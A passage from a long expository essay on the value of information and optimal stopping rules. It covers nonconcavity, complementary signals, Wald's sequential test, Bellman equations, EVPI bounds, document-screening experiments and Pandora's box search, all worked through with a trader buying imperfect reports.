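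Radner and Stiglitz noted that an agent in this position won't buy small quantities of information, and that the agent's demand can jump when the price changes. Suppose the reinvesting trader can buy a report of any accuracy, and each percentage point of accuracy above 50% lowers her growth by the same amount. If a point costs 0.021 doublings per period, she should buy nothing. If it costs 0.019, she should buy a perfect report, which costs 0.95 doublings per period and adds 1. She should never buy a report that is right 60% of the time, whatever the price per point.

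The problem remains whatever units we use to measure information. The trader's growth rate rises in a straight line if we measure her information in bits, but at a fixed price per point of accuracy, the first hundredth of a bit costs far more than the last. Chade and Schlee prove that if the first small amount of information costs an agent something and has no marginal value, no change of units can give the agent diminishing returns after costs.

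### Where the theorem fails

The fixed-stake trader with even chances is one exception. She is indifferent between her two bets, so even slight evidence is enough for her to choose one, and every point of accuracy, including the first, is worth $2. Chade and Schlee give a very similar example.

They also consider sources that occasionally give decisive news. Suppose a source reveals the share's true direction with probability θ and otherwise provides no information. It is worth $100 × θ to the trader with even chances and $40 × θ to the trader who is 80% sure, so the first small amount is worth as much per unit as any other. The theorem doesn't apply here because it requires all changes in belief to be small, and a slight increase in θ slightly raises the chance of a large change. Whitmeyer's result that the best information of each quantity has diminishing returns doesn't conflict with the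 theorem, because it lets the agent pick the most useful kind of information, including rare and decisive news.

Another exception is when θ is the time an agent spends watching a noisy indicator. In a short time t, the agent's belief moves by an amount proportional to the square root of t, which is much larger than t when t is small. The table uses De Lara and Gossner's results to show what the first small amount of information is worth to each trader per unit.

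| What increases from zero | 80% sure, fixed stake | Even chances, fixed stake | Adjustable stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one report above 50% | Zero | Positive | Zero |
| Time spent watching a noisy indicator | Zero | Unlimited | Positive |
| Time spent waiting for rare news | Positive if the news would change her bet, otherwise zero | Positive | Positive |

*A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* (2007) gives a test that depends only on the information. If the average distance that the news moves an agent's belief shrinks faster than the amount of information does, the first small amount has no marginal value for any agent. Otherwise, it has marginal value for at least one decision.

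Several economists have found diminishing returns when measuring information as the number of observations with normally distributed errors. Chade and Schlee show that returns measured this way don't always diminish. In their example, an agent chooses the size a of a project that earns 2a. The project costs a² in the bad state and nothing in the good state. If the states are equally likely, the agent's expected profit is 2 with no observations and 1.5 + 0.5 × eⁿ with n observations. The first observation adds 0.86, the second 2.34 and the third 6.35. The agent makes the project larger as it becomes surer that the state is good, so each new observation applies to a larger project.

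Such growth is impossible if the agent's gain is capped. The trader with the fixed stake can never gain more than $100 from information, so any stretch of increasing returns has to end.

### Learning about what one expects to own

Information can also have increasing returns for investors because what they learn affects what they buy. In *Information Acquisition and Under-Diversification* (Van Nieuwerburgh and Veldkamp, 2008), an investor first decides how much to learn about each of several assets and then chooses a portfolio. The more she knows about an asset, the less risky it is for her, so the more of it she expects to hold. A fact about the asset is then worth more to her because it applies to more shares.

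In their model the payoffs and signals follow normal distributions, and the investor expects to hold

(expected payoff − cost) ÷ (risk aversion × remaining variance)

shares of an asset, where the cost includes the interest she gives up. If research halves the remaining variance, she expects to hold twice as many shares. Suppose that in deciding what to learn, she weighs her expected profit against only the risk that will remain when she buys. Apart from a constant, an asset's contribution to her objective is then

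½ × (1 + S²) × (original variance ÷ remaining variance)

Here S is the asset's Sharpe ratio before any research, which is its expected profit divided by the standard deviation of its payoff. Halving the variance takes half a bit of information. The last factor starts at 1 and doubles with each half bit, to 2, 4 and then 8, so each half bit adds twice as much as the one before.

Suppose she can use one bit to learn about two assets with the same Sharpe ratio. If she divides it equally, the last factors are 2 and 2, for a total of 4. If she uses it all on one asset, they are 4 and 1, for a total of 5. Van Nieuwerburgh and Veldkamp prove that with any number of assets, she should use all her bits on the one with the highest squared Sharpe ratio. An investor with a common kind of utility function, under which she risks a constant share of her wealth as she gets richer, should specialise in the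 same way.

The result depends on the investor's attitude to risk. Studying one asset closely makes her future position in it hard to predict. An investor with standard exponential utility also fully counts this risk of not yet knowing what she will learn, and it exactly cancels the extra profit from specialising, so she is indifferent between all ways of dividing her bits. Rice found that information is worth a fixed amount per bit to this kind of investor.

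It also depends on how research works. Measuring research in bits suits a search in which each finding tells the investor where to look next. If she gathers independent observations instead, and each adds the same amount to the precision of her estimate (one divided by its variance), the objective above rises in a straight line with the number of observations. An investor with exponential utility should then spread her research over the assets she is most uncertain about. Returns can also diminish if research can't remove some of the risk. The incentive to keep studying the same asset then grows until the remaining variance is twice the variance that research can't remove, and declines after that. An investor with enough capacity will therefore move on to a second asset, and later to a third.

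Van Nieuwerburgh and Veldkamp cite some evidence for specialisation. Ivkovic, Sialm and Weisbenner found in 2005 that investors with concentrated portfolios earned up to 3% a year more than diversified ones. We'd expect this if concentrated investors had learned more about the shares they held. But it doesn't show that their research had increasing returns, since they might have known those companies well for other reasons, such as working in the same industry.

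### Facts that are useless apart

Sometimes neither of two facts helps you make a decision on its own, but knowing both settles it. Suppose a company has bid for two contracts but has enough staff for only one. It will have no work if it wins neither, and it will pay penalties for late delivery if it wins both, so its share price will rise only if it wins exactly one. It has an even chance of winning each contract, and the results are independent.

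If the trader learns that the company has won the first contract, the share will rise only if the company loses the second, so the chance of a rise is still 50%. If she learns that it has lost the first, the chance is also 50%. Knowing either result alone is worth $0, but knowing both is worth $100.

An adjustable stake does not help here. One result provides no information about the share's direction, so the reinvesting trader should still stake nothing, while both results together provide a full bit and let her double her money. Her reports had diminishing returns because they were independent once the share's direction was known, but the contract results are not independent in this way. If we know that the share will rise and that the company won one contract, we can infer that it lost the other.

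Returns can increase even when the chances aren't exactly even. If the company has a 60% chance of winning each contract, the share has a 48% chance of rising, and the trader can expect to make $4 by betting on a fall. Learning one result raises this to $20, and learning both raises it to $100. The first result adds $16 and the second adds $80.

*Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) uses the same structure to show why combining forecasts can fail. Suppose one expert knows the first result and another knows the second, and the chances are even. Each tells the trader that a rise is 50% likely. Each forecast is correct given what that expert knows, but the trader can't learn from any average of them that the experts together know the answer.

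Whether facts are complements also depends on the decision. *Informational Substitutes* (2017) gives an example in which each of two signals has one part that answers a question by itself and another that is useful only in combination. Suppose two files both state whether the company is about to be taken over, and each also contains the result of one contract. A trader betting on a takeover needs only one file, while one betting on the contracts needs both.

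### When to buy the best next signal

If an agent with several sources always takes the single observation that is most useful at the moment, it may never try two sources that are of little use separately but very useful together.

Liang, Mu and Syrgkanis (2018), in *Optimal and Myopic Information Acquisition*, studied when this simple method is the best one. They point out that the same two sources can be complements or substitutes, depending on what the agent believes. Suppose an analyst publishes an estimate of a share's value that includes an unknown bias, and another source reveals the bias. If the value and the bias are independent and equally uncertain, the estimate alone removes half of the variance in the trader's beliefs about the value. Learning only the bias removes none of it, and learning both removes all of it. But if she believes the bias always equals the value, either source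 reveals everything and the other adds nothing.

In their model, an agent wants to learn one quantity from several sources with normally distributed errors, and takes a fixed number of observations in each period. They assume that the agent needs every source to learn the quantity exactly. For almost any set of sources, after a finite number of periods, the best plan is to take the observations that are most useful right away. If the agent takes enough observations in each period and chooses them as a group, this plan is best from the start. Both results hold whatever decision the agent faces. As evidence accumulates, the agent's beliefs change so that the sources provide almost independent information, and the agent can then judge each source separately without missing a valuable combination.

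The agent can do much worse if it doesn't need every source. Suppose the trader can observe the share's value directly with an error variance of 10. She can also consult analysts whose estimates have an error variance of 1 but share an unknown bias with a variance of 20. A third source measures the bias with an error variance of 1. If she chooses one observation at a time, the direct source always looks best, because an analyst's estimate has a total error variance of 21 and a measurement of the bias is useless alone. She therefore never learns the bias. In the long run, she needs 2.5 times as many observations to reach the same precision as she would by splitting them equally between analysts' estimates and measurements of the bias. Choosing two observations at a time would avoid this, because one estimate and one measurement of the bias have a combined error variance of about 2, compared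 with 5 for two direct observations.

*Overabundant Information and Learning Traps* (2018) calls this situation a learning trap. It proves that if each agent in a series takes the single most useful observation, the agents can end up learning more slowly than they could have, by an arbitrarily large factor.

In this example, the best plan depends on when the trader will have to stop. If she can take only one observation, she should use the direct source, but if she can take two, she should not use it at all. In *Dynamically Aggregating Diverse Information*, Liang, Mu and Syrgkanis (2021) looked for cases where the best plan does not depend on the stopping time. One of their examples is an investor who divides her attention among the assets in a portfolio to estimate its value. Under certain conditions on her starting beliefs, a single plan gives her the most precise estimate possible at every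 moment. She begins with the most informative asset, adds others at times she can calculate in advance, and ends by dividing her attention among them in constant proportions. This plan is best whatever she will use the estimate for and whenever she stops, so she can decide what to study before she knows how long she will have.

### What a low marginal value shows

If returns diminish at every stage, ten more pieces of information can't be worth more than ten times as much as the next one. The reinvesting trader with independent reports can therefore stop when the next report is worth much less than it costs. If some facts may be complements, the value of the next one doesn't limit the value of the rest. Suppose a share will rise only if an odd number of ten independent events happen, each with an even chance. The first nine facts the trader learns are worth nothing, and the tenth is worth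 $100.

Even a trader who looks a few reports ahead may stop too early. Suppose reports cost 50 cents each and she is 80% sure of a rise. The next report is worth nothing to her, and four reports are worth only $1.09 but cost $2. Eight reports are worth $4.65, which is more than the $4 they cost.

The expected value of perfect information limits the total value of everything she could still learn, however the facts combine. If she were 99% sure of a rise, the limit would be $2, and she could reject any research that cost more without examining the details. After one report in the running example, the limit is still $80, so she shouldn't stop just because a second report is worth nothing on its own. She has to consider the value of several reports together, which is why some stopping rules account for more than the next observation.

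## How to calculate the stopping point

A stopping rule specifies whether an agent should gather more information or act, given what it has seen so far. To compare some rules, suppose the trader starts from even chances and each report costs her $4. She can read one report at a time and can always buy another. For now, assume she loses nothing by waiting.

### Comparing rules at $4 a report

Under the one-step rule, she buys the next report only if that report alone is worth more than it costs. The first report is worth $20 and costs $4, so she buys it. The second is worth nothing on its own because it can't change her bet, so she stops. Her expected result is $20 − $4 = $16.

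She can do slightly better by deciding in advance to read three reports. They are worth $29.60 and cost $12, which leaves $17.60. Five reports would leave $16.51 and seven would leave $14.04, so three is the best fixed number.

Buying a fixed number of reports wastes money, though. If the first two reports agree, which happens 52% of the time, the third can't change the majority. If the trader skips it in those cases, she makes the same bets and saves an average of $2.08, which raises her net result to $19.68.

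If the first two reports disagree, they cancel out and she is back at even chances. She could then keep buying reports in pairs until those pointing one way outnumber the others by two. Each pair has a 52% chance of agreeing, so she needs 1/0.52 = 1.92 pairs on average, or 3.85 reports, which cost $15.38. When a pair agrees, it is right 69.2% of the time (0.36/0.52) and her bet is worth $38.46, so she nets $23.08.

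Pairs no longer work for a lead of three, but we can calculate the odds from the lead itself. Each report in the lead multiplies the odds by 1.5, so a lead of three means odds of 1.5³ = 3.375 to 1. Her bet is then right 77.1% of the time and is worth $54.29. To find the average number of reports, we can use a tally that goes up by one for each right report and down by one for each wrong one. It rises by 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 per report on average. It ends at +3 in 77.1% of cases and at −3 in the rest, which averages 1.63. She therefore reads 1.63/0.2 = 8.14 reports on average. They cost $32.57, and she nets $21.71.

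The same steps give a formula for any lead k and any price c per report. Her net result in dollars is

(100 − 5 × c × k) × (1.5^k − 1)/(1.5^k + 1)

where the last fraction is the chance that she is right minus the chance that she is wrong.

| Rule | Average number of reports | Chance that the bet is right | Value of the reports | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step rule | 1 | 60.0% | $20.00 | $16.00 |
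| Always read three | 3 | 64.8% | $29.60 | $17.60 |
| Always read five | 5 | 68.3% | $36.51 | $16.51 |
| Read until one side leads by two | 3.85 | 69.2% | $38.46 | $23.08 |
| Read until one side leads by three | 8.14 | 77.1% | $54.29 | $21.71 |

A trader who waits for a lead of two reads fewer reports on average than one who always reads five, and she is right more often, because she spends her money on the cases where the evidence is still balanced. Waiting for a lead of three adds $15.82 to the value of her bet but $17.19 to the cost of her reading.

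### Working back from the last report

Backward induction can prove that a stopping rule is the best one possible, which comparing a few rules can't do. The method starts with the last decision the agent might face, finds the best choice there, and uses the value of that choice to find the best choice one step earlier.

Suppose only three reports exist. After reading two, the trader has one decision left. If the two agree, a third report is worth nothing, so she should bet, which is worth $38.46. If they disagree, the third is worth $20 and costs $4, so she should buy it, which is worth $16. One step earlier, she has read a single report. She can bet now and expect $20, or buy the second report and expect

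0.52 × $38.46 + 0.48 × $16 − $4 = $23.68

So she should buy. Before the first report, her prospects are worth $23.68 − $4 = $19.68, and she loses $3.68 if she follows the one-step rule and stops too soon.

The same method gives $21.45 if five reports exist, $22.29 if seven do and $22.70 if nine do. With an unlimited supply the figure is $23.08, so assuming that reports never run out makes little difference here.

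With an unlimited supply there is no last decision to start from. But the trader's prospects then depend only on her current probability of a rise, so a single equation covers every stage. If V(p) is the value of her position when a rise has probability p, and p′ is her probability after the next report, then

V(p) = max{ $100 × (2p − 1), $100 × (1 − 2p), E[V(p′)] − $4 }

The three terms are the values of betting on a rise, betting on a fall, and buying another report. This is a Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, who developed the general method in the 1950s. Arrow, Blackwell and Girshick had already solved the case of two acts and a constant price per observation in *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems* (1949).

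To check the lead of two, call the value of being at even chances v. From there she pays $4 and reaches a lead of one, so a lead of one must be worth v + $4. From a lead of one she pays another $4, and either reaches a lead of two or returns to even chances, so

v + $4 = 0.52 × $38.46 + 0.48 × v − $4

This gives v = $23.08, as before. A lead of one is therefore worth $27.08, more than the $20 from betting at once, so she is right to go on.

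At a lead of two, she can bet and expect $38.46. If she buys another report instead, she has a 53.8% chance of reaching a lead of three, where a bet is worth $54.29, and a 46.2% chance of falling back to a lead of one, which is worth $27.08. The average is $41.73, or $37.73 after paying for the report, so buying it would lose her 73 cents on average. She would lose more by continuing at larger leads, so no rule can beat stopping at two.

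### Wald's test and the two thresholds

The trader's rule is an example of the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald devised during the Second World War. QuantEcon's *A Bayesian Formulation of Friedman and Wald's Problem* recounts how he got the problem from the US government's Statistical Research Group at Columbia University, where the economist Milton Friedman worked.

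Wald considered someone who has to decide which of two hypotheses is true and can make one observation after another. After each observation, she calculates the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of everything seen so far if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. In the procedure given in Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential probability ratio test*, she chooses two numbers in advance, A and a larger number B. She accepts the second hypothesis if the ratio is A or below, accepts the first if it is B or above, and otherwise makes another observation.

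For the trader, the likelihood ratio is 1.5 raised to the power of the lead, which is the number of reports of a rise minus the number of reports of a fall. A lead of two in either direction gives the limits B = 2.25 and A = 1/2.25 = 0.44. Because she started from even chances and stops exactly on one of these limits, she is right 2.25 times for every time she is wrong, whether she stops after two reports or twenty.

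Wald and Wolfowitz (1948) proved in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* that no test with error rates as low as Wald's needs fewer observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true. A trader who fixes the number of reports in advance needs seven to be right at least 69.2% of the time, compared with an average of 3.85 under Wald's test. A particular search can last much longer than average, and about one time in 40 the trader will read more than ten reports before either side leads by two.

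An agent can run Wald's test without knowing prior probabilities or the costs of mistakes and observations, by choosing limits A and B that give acceptable error rates. An agent who knows these costs can calculate the limits instead. Both approaches lead to the same family of rules. Wald and Wolfowitz relied on this connection in their proof, where they showed that every test of Wald's kind is the best rule for some combination of losses and cost per observation.

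QuantEcon explains why there are always two thresholds, with a single range between them where the agent should keep looking. The V-shaped line from the first section shows what the best bet is worth at each probability of a rise. A second line on the same graph can show the value of buying another report and then acting as well as possible. At 0% and 100% this line is $4 below the V, because the trader pays for a report she can't learn anything from. In between, it curves like a hanging chain, while each arm of the V is straight. A curve of this shape that ends below a straight arm can cross it at most once. So if buying is worthwhile anywhere, it is worthwhile between one crossing on the left arm and one on the right.

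At $4 a report, the crossings are at about 32% and 68%. A trader who starts from even chances can only reach certain probabilities, and the first one above 68% is 69.2%, which she reaches when she has read two more reports predicting a rise than a fall. The trader who starts out 80% sure of a rise is already above 68%, so she should bet without reading any reports.

### How price and stakes move the thresholds

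When reports are cheaper, the trader should wait for a larger lead. The table shows the best rule at several prices when the trader starts from even chances.

| Price per report | Best lead to wait for | Chance that the bet is right | Average number of reports | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 12 | 99.2% | 59.1 | $92.56 |
| $1 | 6 | 91.9% | 25.2 | $58.70 |
| $2 | 4 | 83.5% | 13.4 | $40.21 |
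| $4 | 2 | 69.2% | 3.85 | $23.08 |
| $8 | 1 | 60.0% | 1 | $12.00 |
| Over $20 | None | 50.0% | 0 | $0 |

A lead of two is best at any price between about $3.68 and $6.49, so the trader doesn't need to know the price exactly. If the price is near one of these limits, she would lose little by choosing a neighbouring rule.

Only the ratio of the report price to the stakes matters. If she bets $200 instead of $100 and reports still cost $4, every amount is double what it was in the $2 problem, so she should wait for a lead of four, and she nets $80.41.

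The two thresholds can be different distances from 50%. If a losing bet on a rise costs $300 while every other result stays the same, betting on a rise makes money on average only if a rise is more than 75% likely, so her upper threshold can't be below 75%, however expensive the reports are. The distances can also differ because the evidence is lopsided. In QuantEcon's main example, either mistake costs 25 and each observation costs 1.25, but the thresholds are 25.6% and 79.4% because observations have different patterns under the two hypotheses. In simulations with one of the hypotheses true, the decision maker took 2.82 observations on average and was right 80% of the time. Doubling the cost of each observation led to fewer observations and more mistakes.

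The best way to buy observations also depends on how they are priced. Moscarini and Smith (2001), in *The Optimal Level of Experimentation*, point out that an agent who can buy any number of observations at a constant price should buy them one at a time and act once it is convinced enough. If delay reduces the gain from acting, buying several at once may be better.

### Money already spent

The number of reports the trader has already read affects her choice only through her current probability, so it does not appear in her Bellman equation.

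Suppose she has read six reports and they are tied, with neither side ever having led by two. This happens about one time in nine. If starting was worthwhile, continuing is too, because her prospects from this point are the same as they were at the start. She has spent $24, but she can still expect to make $23.08 by continuing, which would leave her 92 cents down overall instead of the $24 she would lose by stopping now.

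The same reasoning applies when she is ahead. At a lead of two she should bet, even if she spent $80 on twenty reports to get there and the price of one more seems small by comparison. Past spending matters only if it changes what she can do next. If it has used up most of her cash, she may be unable to afford the next report or the $100 stake. She may also have few reports left to buy. If only nine exist and she has read six, going on is worth $19.68 instead of $23.08.

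### When looking one step ahead is enough

The one-step rule is far easier to apply than the Bellman equation. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, a chapter on the mathematics of stopping, shows that the rule can make you stop too early but never too late. If the next observation is worth its price on its own, buying it is right, because buying it and then stopping beats stopping now. If it isn't worth its price on its own, stopping may still be a mistake.

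The one-step rule is exactly right in what the chapter calls monotone problems. In these, once the rule calls for stopping, it would also call for stopping at every later stage, whatever the agent saw next. (When the number of observations is unlimited, the theorem also requires that a long enough finite version of the problem gives nearly the same result.) The trader's problem isn't monotone, because the rule calls for stopping after one report, but if she bought a second and it disagreed with the first, the rule would call for buying a third.

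Estimating a quantity is often a monotone problem. Suppose a trader has to estimate a share's value, and any error costs her $100 times its square. Her initial uncertainty and the error in each observation are normally distributed, each with a variance of 1. After n observations, the remaining variance is 1/(n + 1), whatever she has seen. Her expected loss is therefore $100 with no observations, then $50, $33.33, $25, $20 and $16.67 after one to five. The fourth observation saves her $5 and the fifth saves $3.33. If each costs $4, she should buy four and stop, and looking further ahead would not improve on this.

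When a problem isn't monotone, an agent can look further ahead. If the trader looks two reports ahead, she finds the best rule at $4 a report, because she sees that a second report might lead to a useful third. But once she has a lead of two, the next two reports can at worst bring her back to a tie. They can't give her a reason to switch her bet, so she stops however little a report costs. At $1 a report, she would net $34.62, compared with $58.70 from the best rule. In general, a trader who looks k reports ahead never waits for a lead of more than k.

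The chapter gives an example in which looking two steps ahead also fails. An agent counts occurrences of a rare event to estimate the average count. A high first count would make the agent less certain of the average, so further observations would be more valuable. In one case, the agent would stop immediately if it looked only one or two observations ahead, but it would do better to make one observation and then decide whether to make 40 more.

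### A safe test that rarely applies

Further research can't be worth more than the expected value of perfect information (EVPI), so stopping is certainly right once the next observation costs at least as much as the EVPI.

An EVPI above the price of a report doesn't mean the trader should buy one. At a lead of two, she still has a 30.8% chance of being wrong, so the EVPI is $61.54, more than fifteen times the price of a report. Yet she should stop, because she can only buy another 60% report, not perfect information. Even if she makes the best possible use of that report and any after it, it raises the value of her position by just $3.27, which is less than the $4 she would pay for it.

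If she kept reading until the EVPI fell below $4, she would have to be more than 98% sure, which takes a lead of ten. She would read 48 reports on average to get that lead and pay $193 for them. Her bet would then be worth $96.59, so she would lose about $97 overall, a worse result than if she had chosen by tossing a coin.

QuantEcon gives a similar condition for when an agent should make no observations at all. If the two possible mistakes cost L₀ and L₁, the agent should certainly make none once the price of an observation reaches L₀ × L₁/(L₀ + L₁). The trader falls $200 short of the best result when she bets the wrong way, so her limit is $100, which is the EVPI at even chances. Her actual threshold is lower, and she should stop buying reports once they cost more than $20.

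### Stopping a document search

Fletcher and Stevenson (2026), in *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening*, turned the EVPI into a practical stopping rule and tested it on searches of patents and medical research. Someone reads through a ranked list of documents in order to make a yes-or-no decision. Existing methods usually aim to find a given share of the relevant documents. Under Fletcher and Stevenson's rule, the reader continues only if

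(chance that the next document is useful) × EVPI > cost of reading it

They present the left side as an upper limit on the value of the next document, but it isn't one in their patent problem, where a single relevant document settles the question. Suppose an inventor plans to file an application and thinks there is a 10% chance that an earlier patent would invalidate it. If such a patent exists, the next document has a 50% chance of revealing it, and finding out in time would save $200. The EVPI is 10% of $200, or $20, and the next document has a 5% chance of being useful, so the left side is $1. But a useful document would save the full $200, so the next document is worth 5% of $200, or $10. The EVPI and the 5% both already account for the 90% chance that there is nothing to find, so multiplying them counts that chance twice. If reading a document cost $4, an inventor who followed the rule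 would stop too soon.

The rule is therefore best treated as a rough guide. Fletcher and Stevenson tested it on patents and medical research. For patents, they used 1,000 test cases from the CLEF-IP 2009 collection. Half were applications with known invalidating patents in the collection. The other half were patents that no test case cited, which they treated as valid. For medical research, they used 68 test questions from systematic reviews, each about whether a diagnostic test detects more than 75% of cases of a disease. For these questions, evidence builds up gradually, and no single study is decisive.

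They compared three versions of the rule with four other methods. "Greedy" is the rule as stated. "Smooth" replaces the chance that the next document is useful with the average chance over the next K documents. "Batch" compares the total for the next K documents with the cost of reading all K, and then reads them all. Among the other methods, "Budget" reads a fixed number of documents. QBCB stops once there is statistical confidence that it has found a target share of the relevant documents. Kneedle looks for the point where new relevant documents become scarcer. GRLStop is a reinforcement learning system trained to reach a target share.

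The main measure was net utility, the payoff from the final decision minus a penalty for each document read. Fletcher and Stevenson scaled the payoffs so that the two possible gains and two possible losses added up to 1. The penalty per document was 0.001 in the patent task and 0.0001 in the medical task. The percentages in the table show how sure the reader must be before abandoning the application or adopting the diagnostic test.

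| Method | Patents, 80% | Patents, 50% | Patents, 20% | Medical, 80% | Medical, 50% | Medical, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.225 | 0.203 | 0.201 | 0.188 | 0.122 | 0.161 |
| Smooth | 0.225 | 0.209 | 0.200 | 0.186 | 0.118 | 0.157 |
| Batch | 0.224 | 0.206 | 0.200 | 0.223 | 0.129 | 0.196 |
| Budget | 0.142 | 0.129 | 0.116 | 0.210 | 0.115 | 0.236 |
| GRLStop | 0.208 | 0.192 | 0.176 | −0.312 | −0.351 | −0.303 |
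| Kneedle | −1.372 | −1.374 | −1.375 | 0.114 | 0.084 | 0.140 |
| QBCB | −1.898 | −1.898 | −1.898 | 0.170 | 0.072 | 0.175 |

In the patent task, a reader who always made the right decision without reading anything would score 0.25. At the 80% level, Greedy read 3.4 documents on average and made the right decision 89% of the time. QBCB was right every time, but it read 2,148 documents, and the penalty for reading them was more than eight times the value of a perfect decision.

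These results are good evidence against aiming for a target share of relevant documents when a few are enough to decide, but weaker evidence that the new rule is close to the best one. Fletcher and Stevenson didn't let Budget use a fixed number below 100 documents, because reading fewer would have found almost nothing in the medical task. So we don't know how well a patent searcher would do by always reading the first five.

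In the medical task, Batch scored highest at the 80% and 50% levels, but by small margins, and Budget scored highest at the 20% level. At the 80% level, Budget beat Greedy and was 0.013 behind Batch. That gap is about the same as the effect of one wrongly adopted test among the 68 questions, which lowers the average by 0.012.

Fletcher and Stevenson suggest that Batch did well because several documents together can shift a decision when one can't. The trader's second and third reports show that this can happen, but Batch doesn't calculate the combined value of a group. Dividing both sides of its test by K gives Smooth's test. The only difference is that Batch reads the whole group before checking again whether to stop, so its advantage over Smooth came from checking less often.

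### When the size of the difference is unknown

The trader's thresholds stay the same however long she reads, because she knows that she will gain or lose exactly $100. If she has read a hundred reports and they are evenly split, choosing correctly still matters as much as it did at the start. Often, though, an agent doesn't know how much is at stake. Someone choosing between two shares to hold for a year, for example, doesn't know which will do better or by how much.

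Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2018), in *Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices*, compared these two situations. In their model, an agent watches noisy signals about the value of two options, and each unit of time spent watching reduces its payoff by a fixed amount. If the agent knows the size of the difference but not which option is better, it should stop when its probability that one of them is better reaches a constant threshold, as in Wald's test. If the agent is uncertain about both values, with normally distributed beliefs, it should stop when the gap between its two estimates reaches a threshold that falls steadily towards zero over time.

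One reason is that each new signal shifts the estimates less when the agent already has a lot of evidence. The other is that if the two options still look equal after a long search, they are probably nearly equal, so choosing the wrong one would do little harm. In the running example, the trader learns nothing from a tie and starts afresh.

When the trader's reports are tied, the EVPI is always $100. But for someone comparing two shares with equal estimates, it is about 0.4 times the standard deviation of her remaining uncertainty about the difference between them. If that standard deviation is $100, the EVPI is $40. Once research has reduced it to $10, the EVPI is $4, and she shouldn't pay more than that for further research, even though she still has no idea which share is better.

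Fudenberg and colleagues also derived an approximation for long searches, which implies that doubling the time spent reduces the threshold on the gap to about a quarter of its previous value. At any given time, a higher cost of searching never raises the threshold. An agent that expects a large difference between its options, as when choosing between two houses, should search longer on average than one choosing between two lunches, even if the actual difference turns out to be the same.

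The falling threshold applies to the gap between the agent's estimates. The threshold on the running total of the signals also approaches zero eventually, but it may rise first, so a simple falling curve may not be the right stopping rule for that total.

A threshold can also fall when the agent knows the stakes but not the quality of its evidence. Suppose the trader doesn't know how reliable her reports are. A long run of mixed results would suggest that they are little better than coin tosses, so she would have less reason to buy another. Fudenberg and colleagues expect the threshold to fall more slowly in such cases, because only one of the two reasons for it to fall applies. She would expect to learn less, but a mistake would still cost her just as much.

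Fudenberg and colleagues proved that when an agent follows the best rule, its quick decisions are, across many decisions, at least as likely to be correct as its slow ones, provided its initial beliefs match the range of problems it actually faces. This is true even though the agent has more evidence when it decides slowly. It decides quickly when the evidence is clear, and the evidence tends to be clear when the options are far apart. With constant thresholds and a known difference, speed and accuracy are unrelated.

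Many laboratory experiments have found that slower choices are less accurate. In the data Fudenberg and colleagues analysed, an approximation to the best falling threshold described more subjects than a constant threshold did. This doesn't prove that the subjects stopped at the best time. Fudenberg and colleagues also showed that if the penalty for taking longer can vary in any way during a decision, almost any pattern of stopping is the best one for some pattern of penalties.

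### Inspecting several options

So far the agent has been gathering evidence about a single question. It may instead have several options, each with its own cost to investigate, and need to choose only one. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, found the best rule for this problem. He imagined Pandora facing a row of closed boxes. Each contains a reward she can't see until she pays a fee to open the box. She can open as many as she likes, in any order, but keeps only the best reward she finds.

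Weitzman's rule gives each box a reservation price. This is the reward z that Pandora would need to have in hand already for opening the box to be only just worth the fee. If x is the unknown reward in the box, c is the fee, and rewards arrive without delay, then z is the solution of

c = E[ max(x − z, 0) ]

She should open the boxes in order of reservation price, from highest to lowest, and stop when the best reward she has found is greater than the reservation price of every closed box.

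Suppose the trader wants to buy one of two shares, and investigating either costs $10. Share A has a 50% chance of offering a profit of $100, and share B has a 20% chance of offering $200. Otherwise they offer nothing. If she could investigate only one, she should choose A, for an expected profit of $40 after costs, compared with $30 for B. The reservation price of a share that offers either a single possible profit or nothing is that profit minus the ratio of the investigation cost to the chance of success. This is $100 − $10/0.5 = $80 for A and $200 − $10/0.2 = $150 for B. She should start with B because its reservation price is higher. If B offers $200, she buys it and stops. Otherwise, she investigates A. This plan has an expected profit of $62 after costs, compared with $60 if she starts with A.

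The order matters because she can skip the second investigation only if she starts with B. If she starts with A, she will always go on to investigate B, since even a profit of $100 is less than B's reservation price of $150. If she starts with B, she can skip A one time in five and save $10, which accounts for the average difference of $2. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023) gives the same explanation for a similar example.

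In Weitzman's own example, a company can develop one or both of two technologies, A and B, but will use only one. It should start with B, even though A is cheaper and faster to develop, has a higher average payoff and carries less risk. The reason is that B has a one-in-five chance of a payoff so large that it would make A unnecessary. Starting with B is worth slightly more, 56.3 compared with 55.9 for starting with A.

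The reservation price of a box doesn't depend on the other boxes, and Pandora can find it by looking one step ahead. This works because opening a box reveals its whole value and provides no information about the others. The trader's reports are different because they all concern the same question and each leaves some uncertainty about the answer. Weitzman warned that the rule does not easily extend to other problems. It can fail if the rewards are correlated, as they might be for two shares in the same industry, or if Pandora can inspect a box in stages and stop partway through.

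*Whether or not to open Pandora's box* (Doval, 2017) showed that the rule can also fail if she is allowed to take a box without opening it. Investors can do this by buying a share they haven't researched. Suppose the trader has investigated share B and found that it offers nothing. Under Weitzman's rule, she would pay $10 to investigate A and expect $40 after costs. But A never loses money in this example, so she can buy it without investigating and expect $50. Her plan as a whole is then worth $70 instead of $62, and she stops her research one share earlier.

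## What waiting costs, and learning while trading

So far the trader has paid money for her reports, and the amount she can win or lose hasn't depended on how long she searches. Suppose instead that the reports are free but take time to read, and that the $100 she can win or lose shrinks by 15% with each report, as it might if rivals were acting on the same news.

### Free reports that take too long

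If she reads one report, she expects 0.85 × $20 = $17. The table shows what happens if she reads more before betting.

| Reports read | Value at full stakes | Stakes left | Value after the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20.0 | 85.0% | $17.0 |
| 3 | $29.6 | 61.4% | $18.2 |
| 5 | $36.5 | 44.4% | $16.2 |
| 7 | $42.0 | 32.1% | $13.5 |

Among these fixed plans, reading three reports is best. If she read twenty, she would have less than $4 left to win, so she would do worse than with one report even if the twenty made her certain. This doesn't contradict Good's proof that free information never lowers the expected result, because the proof assumes the agent has the same choices after looking as before.

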